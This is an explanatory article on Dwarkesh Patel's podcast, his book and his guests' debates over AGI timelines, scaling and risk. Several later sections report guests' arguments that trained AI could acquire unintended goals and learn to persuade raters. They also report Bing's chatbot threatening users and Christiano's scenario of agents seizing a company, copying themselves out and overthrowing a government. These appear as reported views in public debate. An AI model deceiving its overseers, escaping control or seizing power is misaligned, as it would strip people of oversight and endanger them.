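# Dwarkesh Patel on AGI timelines, scaling and automation

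## Who is Dwarkesh Patel, and what are his podcast and book?

Dwarkesh Patel is a writer and interviewer in San Francisco who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, a long-form show about artificial intelligence, science and history. His guests have included the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, along with many of the researchers who design and train AI models. His own views are worth documenting because he interviews the people who build AI and then argues with them in print, which leaves a dated record that anyone can check. In November 2026, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. He now expects it by 2030, and defines it as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

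### From The Lunar Society to the Dwarkesh Podcast

Patel started the show in 2020, when he was 19 and studying computer science at the University of Texas at Austin. The pandemic had moved his classes online and he was bored. According to a New York Times profile quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh!* (2026), he wrote unprompted to Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, to explain how three of Caplan's books had changed his thinking. After a friendly exchange, he asked Caplan for an interview, which he recorded from his dorm room. Caplan then helped him reach other economists at the university. In *My Dwarkesh Story*, Caplan acknowledges that Patel would probably have done just as well without him.

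The podcast was originally called The Lunar Society, after the eighteenth-century Birmingham club where James Watt, Josiah Wedgwood and their friends discussed science and industry. Patel explains in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The mission* that he renamed it after himself because people kept mistaking it for a cryptocurrency podcast ("to the moon!!!").

The podcast stayed small for some time. Around Patel's graduation, Anil Varanasi, co-founder of the networking company Meter and one of a few hundred listeners, gave him $10,000 to keep going for six months. In a progress update for the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2024, Patel recalled that he had been "2 months away from quitting the podcast for 2 years". He planned to start a company instead, selling a thin product built on OpenAI's GPT models.

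Patel turned to AI when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within months, according to Sophia Brown-Heidenreich's *Between Hype and History* (American Affairs, 2026), he had released interviews with the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, the investor Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. TIME listed him among the hundred most influential people in AI in *Dwarkesh Patel* (2024). By September 2026 his YouTube channel had 1.4 million followers, according to *Dwarkeshpatel*, a page on the third-party tracker CreatorDB.

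Many of Patel's listeners work in AI, including 45.1% of the roughly 660 people who answered his audience survey in June 2024. He reports this figure to advertisers in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Sponsor the podcast*, but warns that respondents found the survey through his Twitter account, so the share among all listeners could be quite different.

### How he works

Patel spends up to two weeks preparing for a guest. The New York Times profile, as excerpted in *Monday AI Radar 23*, describes flash cards and "question trees" that map out where a conversation might go. Friends have tutored him in economics, computer hardware and physics. He chooses guests based on whether he would learn a lot from the two weeks of reading, and turns down most people who ask to come on. If an interview doesn't get to what he wanted to know, he sometimes asks the guest to record it again, and sometimes never releases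 it.

The resulting questions are technical. *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with the OpenAI researcher, conducted just after the company announced that 10,000 AI agents (copies of a model working largely by themselves) had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics in 88 hours. The agents used 130 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Patel had calculated that one person thinking full-time would need about 4,000 years for that much thought, and he asked why the difficulty of working together had not made so many agents less efficient. Brown answered that "we don't have very good science" on agents at that scale. Patel publishes transcripts of these interviews, with timestamps and links to the terms and papers mentioned.

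He rarely stops to explain things for newcomers, and finds it patronising when other shows do. He thought his 2024 conversation with Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two friends who were AI researchers, was too technical to be popular. It went viral and drew more listeners than the two episodes with famous chief executives he had released just before it.

Patel argues for his own views in essays. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Essays* page goes back to 2022 and includes a June 2023 reply to Andreessen, published a few months after their interview, in which Patel called it "obviously false" that developers will completely control any system they build. He thinks writing improves his interviews because a guest reveals more when the host has a position to defend, and he judged his AI interviews "far better" after he wrote an essay on scaling in December 2023. He also writes because the best-informed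 people are less free to explain their thinking as AI companies grow more secretive. He regards Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher with nothing in particular to sell, as a rare exception. This secrecy limits the interviews as evidence, since a guest from a leading lab may know a good deal that they cannot say.

Readers of the Dwarkesh Podcast website seem to value the essays at least as much as the talk. His June 2025 essay on why AGI was not around the corner has about 1,450 likes there, against roughly 340 for the Karpathy interview, though people who only listen would hardly show up in that count. He also answers his readers. Eleven days after the November 2026 forecast, Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, went through their comments with his general manager, starting with a man who doubted that Patel had "a real job" in which he used AI every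 day. (Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better.)

TIME noted in 2024 that some critics find podcasts of this kind too friendly to technology executives, letting them ramble where a newspaper reporter would push back. Patel does mostly avoid the controversies surrounding his guests. American Affairs credits this restraint with winning the trust that gets people to think out loud about the technology. The approach suits questions about how a model learns much better than questions about a company's conduct, for which readers will need other sources.

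### Who pays for it

Grants kept the podcast going at first. Varanasi gave $10,000, a funder called Effective Ideas gave a smaller sum, and the economist Tyler Cowen's Emergent Ventures programme later contributed too. Advertising has since become the podcast's main source of income. Patel sells each sponsor a 60-second spot in the middle of an episode and a place in his newsletter, and agrees not to advertise its direct competitors during the deal. In 2024 he wrote that he turned down most potential sponsors and that a single ad took him more than a day of work.

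Some of the podcast's advertisers are AI companies. Patel has named Google and Labelbox, which supplies training data to AI developers, as his long-term sponsors. Google also paid for *What will automated firms look like?*, the podcast's film of his essay on companies staffed entirely by AI. His collaborators generated the whole film with Google's video model Veo 2. In September 2026, Grok Bot, an AI agent from Elon Musk's xAI, sponsored the Noam Brown episode. It also sponsored the panel in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). In both ads, Patel said his team used Grok Bot to help produce the show. The trading firm Jane Street and the software-testing company Antithesis have also bought ads.

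Patel has at least one investment in the field. In the notes to a May 2026 episode, reproduced in Radoxo's *Dwarkesh Podcast* directory, he disclosed that he was an angel investor in MatX, the chip start-up whose chief executive he was interviewing. He has never worked for an AI lab, which American Affairs gives as the reason he is free of financial conflicts of interest, but he has other kinds of financial ties. None of this shows that money has changed his questions.

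### Scaling, training and timelines

The guests seldom define their terms, most of which concern large language models (LLMs). These are the neural networks behind systems such as GPT and Claude, and they learn by predicting text.

Scaling means improving these models by training larger ones on more data with more computing power. In *Dwarkesh Patel*, a 2025 Limitless interview, he said the computing power used for the most advanced systems had grown about fourfold a year over the previous decade. At that rate, a training run after nine years uses about 262,000 times as much computation as one in the first year. Researchers count computation in individual arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, and describe its growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Fourfold annual growth adds one order of magnitude roughly every twenty months. Patel did not think this growth could continue past 2030,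 because it would exhaust the available electricity, chip factories and share of the economy.

Most of that computation has gone into pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Given the words "table salt is sodium", it must guess what comes next. If it assigns "chloride" a probability of 0.5, its error (the "loss", which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability) is 0.69; at 0.9, the loss is 0.11. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average loss over trillions of guesses. A model can hardly predict chemistry papers or computer code well without learning some chemistry and programming. The scaling boom rests on an empirical finding, which researchers call the scaling laws, that the average loss falls very predictably as computation grows. Patel had asked many researchers why this happens, and his summary was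 "I don't think we understand."

Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes afterwards. The model tries problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes successful attempts more likely. For example, the model might write sixteen solutions to 17 times 24. If three of them end in 408, training strengthens the reasoning in those three. If none do, there is nothing to reward. Patel told Limitless that this is why the method became workable only once models were good enough to be right some of the time. Developers have since applied it beyond mathematics and code. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel.

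Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. A program that could take over the whole job of an accountant, and those of a lawyer and an editor too, would be close to AGI, while one that only drafts the accountant's letters falls well short. Patel's own test, from December 2025, is the complete automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, as in "AGI by 2032". Two people who agree about everything the technology will do can still give dates ten years apart if one means an AI that passes professional exams and the other means one that replaces professionals.

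### *The Scaling Era*

Patel's book, *The Scaling Era: An Oral History of AI, 2019–2025*, collects excerpts from his podcast interviews. Gavin Leech edited it, and Stripe Press published it in 2025. Patel announced the digital edition while the print edition was still on preorder. The book opens with a primer on machine learning, followed by eight chapters on scaling, the inputs AI needs, evaluations (tests of what models can do), the inner workings of models, safety, economic and social impact, a possible "intelligence explosion" in which AI speeds up its own development, and timelines. Each chapter begins with Patel's synthesis and then presents about a dozen excerpts from different guests. The book also includes previously unreleased interviews with Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan and researcher Ajeya Cotra, essays by other writers, and Patel's 2023 essay on scaling.

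The arrangement lets a reader compare answers that are hours apart in the audio. Asked why scaling works, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says "we still don't know", and Kaplan, Sutskever and the researcher Carl Shulman offer partial accounts. Read together, the excerpts suggest that the whole field is uncertain, and that no single guest is just being modest or cautious. American Affairs argues that the guests disagree more than one would expect if they were merely promoting their products.

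The book compares guests most directly in its last chapter, where they say when they expect AGI. Their dates range from 2025 to 2040, and some decline to answer. In a footnote that Arena Magazine's *Dwarkesh Patel's Chronicle of Intelligence* singles out as one of the book's most revealing sentences, Patel warns that each interviewee uses a different definition of AGI. He also recorded the conversations over several years, so a forecast made before a major advance can appear beside one made after it. The fifteen-year spread therefore reflects differences in definition and timing as well as real disagreement.

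The most substantial review, by Brown-Heidenreich in American Affairs, is sharpest on how the book's form differs from most oral history. Oral historians have usually interviewed people outside positions of power, on the theory that official archives miss their view of events. Studs Terkel interviewed steelworkers and Alessandro Portelli recorded coal miners, whereas Patel interviewed Mark Zuckerberg and Satya Nadella. The book contains almost nothing from the people whose jobs his interviewees expect to automate, and little for policymakers.

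Her own review contains much of a fair reply. She finds the written record of the AI industry poor, because people in it share so much of their thinking in conversation, private messages and shared documents, and the large labs publish less than they did five years ago. Filling such gaps is what oral historians do, even when the people they interview are rich. But this defends the book only as a source on what AI developers believed, not as an account of what AI has meant to everyone else.

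Reviewers also disagree about how hard the book is to read. The AI Policy Bulletin's reviewer complained that Patel doesn't define his terms. Someone replying on Goodreads, apparently Leech, counted 140 definitions and pointed out that the same reviewer had praised the glossary. Both have a point, since the margins are full of definitions but the book doesn't introduce the speakers until an appendix.

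The choice of speakers is the more serious problem for anyone using the book's forecasts. The book leaves out Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who considers LLMs a dead end, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has argued for years that scaling will hit fundamental limits. Its main dissenter is François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI reasoning test. American Affairs calls the result "a community talking to itself". Patel has since interviewed Karpathy and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Both are more cautious about what scaling alone can do, but Brown-Heidenreich doubts that even they count as sceptics, since they too expect AI to be at least a trillion-dollar industry. The range from 2025 to 2040 therefore reflects the people Patel chose to interview, and AI researchers as a whole may well hold a wider range of views.

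## What have his guests argued about when AGI will come and how dangerous it is?

In August 2023 Dario Amodei told Patel that within two or three years someone might talk to an AI for an hour and find it much like a generally well-educated human. When Amodei came back in February 2026, Patel granted that the prediction had been right. But he was still unsatisfied, because he had assumed such a system could also automate large parts of white-collar work, and it couldn't. Some of his guests think more training of the same kind will close that gap, while others think the models lack something basic.

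### Whether scaling is enough

Amodei is in the first group. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Patel's 2023 interview, he roughly explained why bigger models keep improving. Some patterns in language are very common, such as verbs following nouns, and others are rare and subtle, so each tenfold increase in scale lets a model learn rarer ones. He could predict a model's average error, sometimes to several significant figures, but not when it would learn arithmetic or programming. He also warned that an AI might pass the hour-long conversation and still be unable to do most AI research or change how the economy works. The shortfall Patel noticed in 2026 is therefore stronger evidence against Patel's expectation than against Amodei's forecast.

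Patel's best question in 2023 was why the models hadn't discovered anything, even though they had memorised nearly everything people have written. A moderately intelligent person who knew that much, he argued, would surely start connecting symptoms and spotting cures. Amodei admitted that he didn't really have an answer, but guessed that the models had the knowledge and still lacked the skill, which scaling would supply. The Millennium Prize solution of 2026 supports his guess, at least in mathematics, although it took thousands of cooperating agents as well as a better model.

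Amodei forecast a "country of geniuses in a data center" in his second interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei*. He meant AI that matches Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can use any software a person uses at work. He put the chance of getting it within ten years at 90%, and had a roughly 50/50 hunch that it would take only one to three. He said reinforcement learning now shows the same pattern as pretraining, with scores on many kinds of task rising steadily each time training grows tenfold. His remaining technical doubt was about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

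Patel replied that his video editors spend months learning his tastes and his audience's. He said language models are perhaps seven out of ten at picking clips from a transcript, and he can't coach them to improve. He also asked why companies were paying to teach models to use Slack if a general learner was about to arrive. Amodei compared this training to the broad internet text that made GPT-2 much more general than GPT-1, because both use variety to help skills carry over to new tasks. He added that a model can already learn a good deal from a million tokens in its context, which would take a person days or weeks to read. He thought this might be enough for the country of geniuses, and saw a good chance of true on-the-job learning within a year or two anyway.

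Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if Amodei believed all that. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, reaching $9–10 billion in 2025. Amodei explained that if he bought enough for two more years of such growth and the growth came one year late, the company would go bankrupt. He was fairly sure of the technology but much less sure how fast customers would adopt it. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that outsiders can't judge how confident he is from Anthropic's spending.

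Anthropic had predicted systems of this kind for late 2026 or early 2027. In his November 2026 essay, Patel still placed AI that matches the best human AI researchers between a couple of months and a couple of years away, so the earlier of Anthropic's dates is passing without it. Amodei's hunch was one to three years, which gives him until early 2029.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, took a middle position in February 2024. He told Patel, in *Demis Hassabis*, that large models were clearly necessary for AGI but probably insufficient, and that they needed planning and search on top. His example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. The better a player understands the game, the less it has to search. A brute-force chess program examines millions of positions before each move, AlphaZero tens of thousands, and a human grandmaster perhaps a few hundred.

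Patel saw two obstacles. Running a language model at every branch of a search would take an enormous amount of computing power, and a line of thought has no equivalent of winning at Go for the system to reward. Hassabis expected better models to reduce the amount of search needed. He thought scientific problems often do have a goal that can be specified, though he conceded that real-world goals were harder. Developers have since achieved much of what he wanted with RLVR, mostly without AlphaZero's branching search. Hassabis gave no exact date for AGI, but said he wouldn't be surprised to see AGI-like systems within a decade, and that DeepMind was on track with the twenty-year plan it made in 2010.

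In March 2023, Ilya Sutskever, who has since left OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), told Patel that the existing approach would go "really, really far" but probably wasn't quite the form AGI would take. His November 2025 interview, "We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research", was therefore less of a reversal than its title might suggest. In it, he dated the age of scaling to roughly 2020–2025 and doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

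His reason was that models are far worse than people at applying what they have learned to new situations. He described a model that does superbly on hard coding tests but fixes a bug by introducing another, then fixes that one by bringing back the first. He compared the model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, while another student practises for only 100 and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career.

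Evolution might explain the human advantage, since it has had hundreds of millions of years to prepare brains for seeing and moving. Sutskever accepts this explanation for a teenager who learns to drive in ten hours, but doubts it for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have shaped us for them. He concludes that people may have a better way of learning, and suspects that part of it is an internal sense of how things are going. A learner driver knows at once that a turn went badly, whereas a model in ordinary reinforcement learning learns nothing until it has finished the task and received a grade. Sutskever said he had ideas about the missing principle but couldn't discuss them, so nobody outside SSI can judge the most important part of his case.

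Patel asked how SSI would tell which of fifty ideas was the next great one without a large lab's computers. By public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, while SSI had raised $3 billion. Sutskever answered that the big labs use much of their computing power to serve customers. He added that the experiments behind the transformer, the design used in today's language models, needed no more than 64 chips of the kind available in 2017.

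He expected a system that learns as well as a human in five to twenty years, or between 2030 and 2045. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. The mathematical results of 2026 show how far the current approach can go, but they don't refute him, because his 10,000-hour student should do well in mathematics, where answers are easiest to check and practice is most plentiful.

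Amodei and Sutskever agree that models need far more examples than people do. Amodei calls this a puzzle that probably doesn't matter, because pretraining has to do some of what evolution did for humans as well as the learning itself. If a model could learn an unfamiliar job as quickly as a new employee, that would settle much of the argument in Amodei's favour.

### How fast it could go

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was less concerned with which method produces human-level AI than with what happens afterward. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023, he started from the history of computer chips. Over several decades, computing performance had risen about a million-fold, while research effort had grown only about 18-fold. A million-fold rise is twenty doublings and an 18-fold rise is a little over four, so each doubling of effort came with nearly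 five doublings of performance. That ratio already accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

In the past those gains did not feed back into the research effort, because a faster chip does not produce more chip designers. Once AI does the research, doubling performance lets the same hardware run twice as many AI researchers. If the old ratio held, their work would yield almost five further doublings. The process sustains itself if each doubling yields one more, speeds up if it yields more than one, and fades if it yields less.

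The argument is weakest where it applies history to the future. Chip researchers also had new factories and years of experiments, and a lab that multiplies its researchers overnight has neither. In February 2026, Patel raised a practical version of this objection with Amodei, asking why no company with the best AI coding tool had pulled away from the others if such tools helped so much. Amodei replied that the tools were speeding up Anthropic's work by only about 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. He also cited Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a job that don't get faster limit how much the whole job can speed up. If AI made half of a researcher's work instantaneous, the research would still go only twice as fast.

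Better evidence came in November 2026, when METR, an independent evaluation organisation, reported on its three months inside Anthropic. Patel cites its conclusion as a sign that AI is already dramatically speeding up AI progress, and in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) he describes the speedup as a doubling. This supports the first turn of Shulman's loop, but it can't show whether the ratio will stay above one for many turns, as an intelligence explosion requires.

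Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a simpler argument for an early date in his June 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, which accompanied his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, models went from roughly the level of a preschooler to that of a clever high-school student. Over the next four years, he expected two to three further orders of magnitude from computing power and one to three from more efficient algorithms, with a best guess of about five in total, or a factor of 100,000. He also expected chatbots to become agents that could use a computer and work for long periods. A second jump as large as the first, he argued, would produce AGI by 2027.

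The counting is sound, but nothing guarantees that another five orders of magnitude will bring another jump of the same size. A schoolchild is also a poor measure of a system that writes sonnets well but forgets what its employer told it last week. His forecast has a year left to come true, and it looks far less eccentric than it did in 2024.

Aschenbrenner drew political conclusions from the date. He expected training clusters costing a trillion dollars by about 2030, and he wanted them built in the United States and allied countries. He also thought the labs' security was so poor that China could steal what they built. He believed the American government would eventually have to take charge of AI development, much as it did with the atomic bomb. Patel objected most to government control, because it would give one government a monopoly on superintelligence. Aschenbrenner thought a government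 bound by a constitution was still safer than a private company whose chief executive answered to very few people.

### Whether AI will want what its makers intend

Eliezer Yudkowsky told Patel in April 2023 that reaching AGI with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. He argued that training selects for behaviour and leaves the motives behind it largely to chance. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but they came to want things like sex and ice cream, and they invented contraception. Likewise, an AI trained to please human raters could end up wanting something that merely coincided with their approval during training. The difference would show only once the AI was powerful enough to get what it wanted without them, and most of the things it might want would be incompatible with human survival.

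Patel objected that language models learn from human writing, so they should start out closer to human values than a random mind would. Yudkowsky replied that predicting people is different from being like them, as an actor can play a drunk while sober. Patel also hoped that AI could help solve alignment. Yudkowsky answered that people can't reliably tell a good solution from a persuasive one, so rewarding the solutions they approve of would train an AI to persuade. Patel then asked what a pause in AI development would be for if alignment wasn't going to be solved in a few years, and Yudkowsky suggested using the time to make humans more intelligent.

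Patel returned to the evolutionary argument with Sutskever in 2025, this time suggesting that evolution might be an example of alignment working, because emotions that evolved in a completely different environment still steer human behaviour. People still want status, for instance, although very different things now earn it. Sutskever found it mysterious that genes could instil such an abstract desire so reliably. The example shows that old goals can survive a great increase in intelligence, but it offers little practical help because nobody knows how evolution did it.

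Yudkowsky has generally refused to put dates on his prediction, which makes it hard to score. Amodei agrees with part of it, however. He said in 2023 that scaling teaches a model facts but doesn't give it any particular values.

Patel was never as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, but he also rejected the opposite view. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen dismissed the danger on the grounds that AI is a machine that people build, own and control. Patel replied in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* that building something doesn't ensure control of it. That February, for example, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot had threatened some users and urged a journalist to leave his wife, though nobody at Microsoft wanted it to. This establishes much less than Yudkowsky claimed, since a chatbot misbehaving is far less serious than one taking over, and Microsoft could simply restrict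 it. But it is enough to refute Andreessen's argument, which depended on the assumption that people automatically control what they build.

### November 2026

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings, and later led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. On his first visit to the podcast, in October 2023, he put the chance of AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures all of a star's energy, at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In November 2026 he told Patel there was about a one in three chance that superintelligence strong enough to overthrow a government would arrive within a year. He had just joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

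That figure assumes that nobody slows down. He put the risk of an AI takeover within the year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers press ahead at full speed. Much like Shulman, he argues that AI development is automating itself, which rapidly increases the amount and quality of the labour going into it. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the scenario Christiano described, in which a swarm of agents inside an AI company takes control of the company, copies itself out and runs the internet's infrastructure before overthrowing the government. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

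Christiano wants the labs to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence halfway through its development, and an American lab that saw its models going wrong could no longer risk stopping. Aschenbrenner had made the same complaint about security in 2024, but he wanted it fixed so that America could win the race, while Christiano wants America to be able to slow down. Christiano doesn't think any single current method has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. The remaining hope is that AIs will work out how to do it during the intelligence explosion, which Yudkowsky had rejected in 2023.

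Patel and Christiano spent more than twenty minutes discussing whether an AI that had trained only inside a data centre could cope outside one. Christiano thought such an AI could still have abilities that left humans very little chance of competing with or controlling it. Patel also pointed out that AI companies' revenue growth was slowing while METR was reporting faster progress.

The alarming forecasts of that month are not independent. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Christiano's numbers and a new set from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as reactions to the same METR report. If METR overestimated the speed-up, several forecasts will have to move back together.

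Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project debated Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, on Patel's podcast at the end of November. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gives an over 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gives about 20%. Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and that limitations such as its need for large amounts of data would then "melt away" fairly quickly.

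They disagree mainly about what Erdil calls the software-only singularity. This is the idea that even if a lab's computing power and real-world data stayed roughly fixed, better AI researchers could use them so much more efficiently that ten years of progress would fit into six months. For that to happen, Shulman's ratio would have to hold without new chips, and Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that it would. His median date for full automation is 2040, but his views have changed too. In 2025, when he was running Mechanize, a start-up in which Patel had invested, he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AGI was at least twenty years off and an intelligence explosion wasn't plausible.

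Patel had expected a debate, but Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on more than he anticipated. Both say that the gap between 20% and 50% makes little difference to what should be done, because a sensible plan is needed either way and nobody has one. They also agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty, which is nearly the reverse of Aschenbrenner's advice. They disagree about a pause, which Erdil thinks would come too early, and about how AIs that vastly outnumber and outthink people would treat them. Today's models mostly seem nice, but it is unclear how much that reveals about far more powerful ones. Kokotajlo expects misaligned AIs to be in charge within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially, though he corrected Patel for saying that he expected everyone to be dead by then.

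They finished with predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed and AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop.

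## Why did he think AGI was further away than many of his guests did?

Patel first set out his doubts at length in *Will scaling work?*, an essay he wrote in December 2023, eight months after GPT-4's release. It takes the form of a debate between two characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic warned that developers would run out of good text in 2024, long before their models could do scientific research.

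### Running out of text

The Skeptic started from an estimate that training an AI that could write a convincing scientific paper would take 1e35 FLOPs (a 1 followed by 35 zeros), about a billion times what the largest models of the day had used. The computation needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, multiplied by the amount of text it reads. The efficient way to scale up is to increase both in the same proportion, so a billionfold increase in computation takes about 32,000 times as many parameters and 32,000 times as much text. Patel's estimate of the text shortfall was a little higher, with training needing about 100,000 times as much text as seemed to exist.

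He suspected that people heard "five orders of magnitude" and thought it meant five times. Two doublings nearly close a fivefold gap, but five orders of magnitude is a 100,000-fold gap, which takes about seventeen. Developers could also train on images or reuse the same text, but the Skeptic thought each trick would give a one-time boost, while the shortfall grew with every new model.

That left synthetic data, which models generate for their own training, much as DeepMind's AlphaGo improved by playing against itself. The Skeptic raised two obstacles that Patel would put to Hassabis two months later: the amount of computing that search requires and the lack of a clear win to reward. The Believer replied that a model needn't judge its own work perfectly, as long as it judges reasoning better than it produces it. If a model writes a correct 500-line program once in a hundred tries, rewarding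 that success might raise the rate to ninety in a hundred, and the model could then start on 1,000-line programs.

At the end, Patel gave his own estimate of a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would produce AGI by 2040. He gave a 30% chance that the Skeptic was right and that LLMs and anything like them would fail. He also assumed that knowing what the labs weren't publishing would shorten his timeline.

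The Believer had described RLVR fairly accurately, and because of it several of the Skeptic's claims no longer hold. The Skeptic had said that models couldn't correct their own reasoning, but by June 2025 Patel was reading the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 and seeing them drop lines of thought that weren't working. The Skeptic had also pointed to SWE-bench, a test of whether a model can complete real code changes by itself, on which GPT-4 scored 1.7% and Claude 2 scored 4.8%. Eighteen months later, Patel could give Anthropic's Claude Code a vague description and have a working application in ten minutes.

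The Skeptic's boldest claim was that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a model already has. Patel now describes how models went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. If repeatedly strengthening existing abilities can take a model that far, the objection has little force. One could still defend the claim, because pretraining improved over the same years and reinforcement learning still depends on a model that succeeds occasionally.

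The figure of 1e35 FLOPs also looks much too high. In mid-2025 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected developers to reach about 1e27 soon, a hundred million times less. Another year or two of fourfold growth hardly narrows that gap, yet models are already producing important mathematics.

Pretraining hasn't stalled for lack of text either. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI measured the loss on a sample of its own code, so the acceleration may be smaller for other kinds of text. The acceleration could also have causes besides synthetic data.

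One of the Skeptic's complaints, that a model has to be trained on an idea many times in many contexts to grasp it, has held up better. A child who learns that the sun is at the centre of the solar system immediately sees the night sky differently, but a model with no astronomy in its training can't get that insight from a single copy of Copernicus. Patel left this complaint in an appendix, among the considerations he didn't feel he understood well enough, but a version of it became his main argument.

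### Learning on the job

By June 2025 Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to build small LLM tools for his show. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described asking models to tidy up transcripts, choose clips to post and help write essays. These short, text-only tasks should suit a language model perfectly, but he rated the results five out of ten. He was more troubled that the results did not improve. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things for themselves, without anyone designing exercises for them. The models lacked continual learning, the ability to improve lastingly from experience after deployment.

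He illustrated the problem by imagining an odd way to teach the saxophone. Normally a child blows into the instrument, hears how it sounds and adjusts. In his example, she gets one attempt, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next child reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No child would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became, but all a user can do to teach a model is rewrite its instructions, as the teacher rewrites the notes.

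Models do learn within a session. When Patel rewrote a bad paragraph himself and showed the model the result, its suggestions for the next paragraph could be good. But the model lost what it had learned when the session ended. Claude Code compressed long sessions into summaries to get around this, but it would then undo hard-won improvements it had made with Patel, because the summary left out the reasons for them.

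Patel disagreed with Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, who were then both at Anthropic. Bricken had said on the podcast that white-collar jobs would probably be automated within five years even if AI progress stopped, because companies could collect enough data on each task. Patel thought that if progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He still paid a person to rewrite his transcripts, although a model could already do it.

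He also doubted the pair's forecast that by the end of 2026 an AI would do a person's taxes when told to. Such a system might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, which makes training slow. The internet also has no archive of people using computers comparable to its archive of text. Even simple ideas take a long time to get working, he argued, pointing to the two years he counted between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

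Patel gave even odds to two predictions. The first was that by 2028 an AI would do his small company's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week. The second was that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person, so that after six months an AI video editor would know his preferences as well as a human editor would.

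He nonetheless wrote that AGI would come "this decade or bust". Computing power can't keep growing fourfold a year past 2030, for the reasons he also gave Limitless. After that, most progress has to come from better algorithms, and researchers will already have found the easiest ones. The chance of AGI in any one year should then drop sharply. If he gave even odds for 2032 and expected that drop, he must have put much of his probability before 2030 and spread the rest over the decades afterwards. He thought an ordinary-looking 2030s and a dangerous superintelligence in 2028 were both quite possible.

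Kokotajlo replied that he and Patel hardly disagreed about when AI could do taxes. He expected AI to outperform the best human programmers by early 2028, and thought that was roughly the same milestone. But he gave even odds on continual learning by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel, because he expected that AI to speed up AI research. An invention that seems due in 2032 would then arrive within months. Continual learning might start crudely, with developers retraining a model every week, and later every day, on what it had done at work. His argument assumes that AI can automate research before it can learn like a person, which Patel did not yet believe.

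Greenblatt's median date was also about 2032, but he thought Patel had misidentified the difference between humans and models. He argued that people on the job notice when something goes well or badly and adjust, and that the brain probably does something much like reinforcement learning when they do. Models are worse at this because they can't judge their own work reliably enough to train on those judgments, and because they learn less from each attempt (their sample efficiency is low). These are differences of degree, and models are improving at both.

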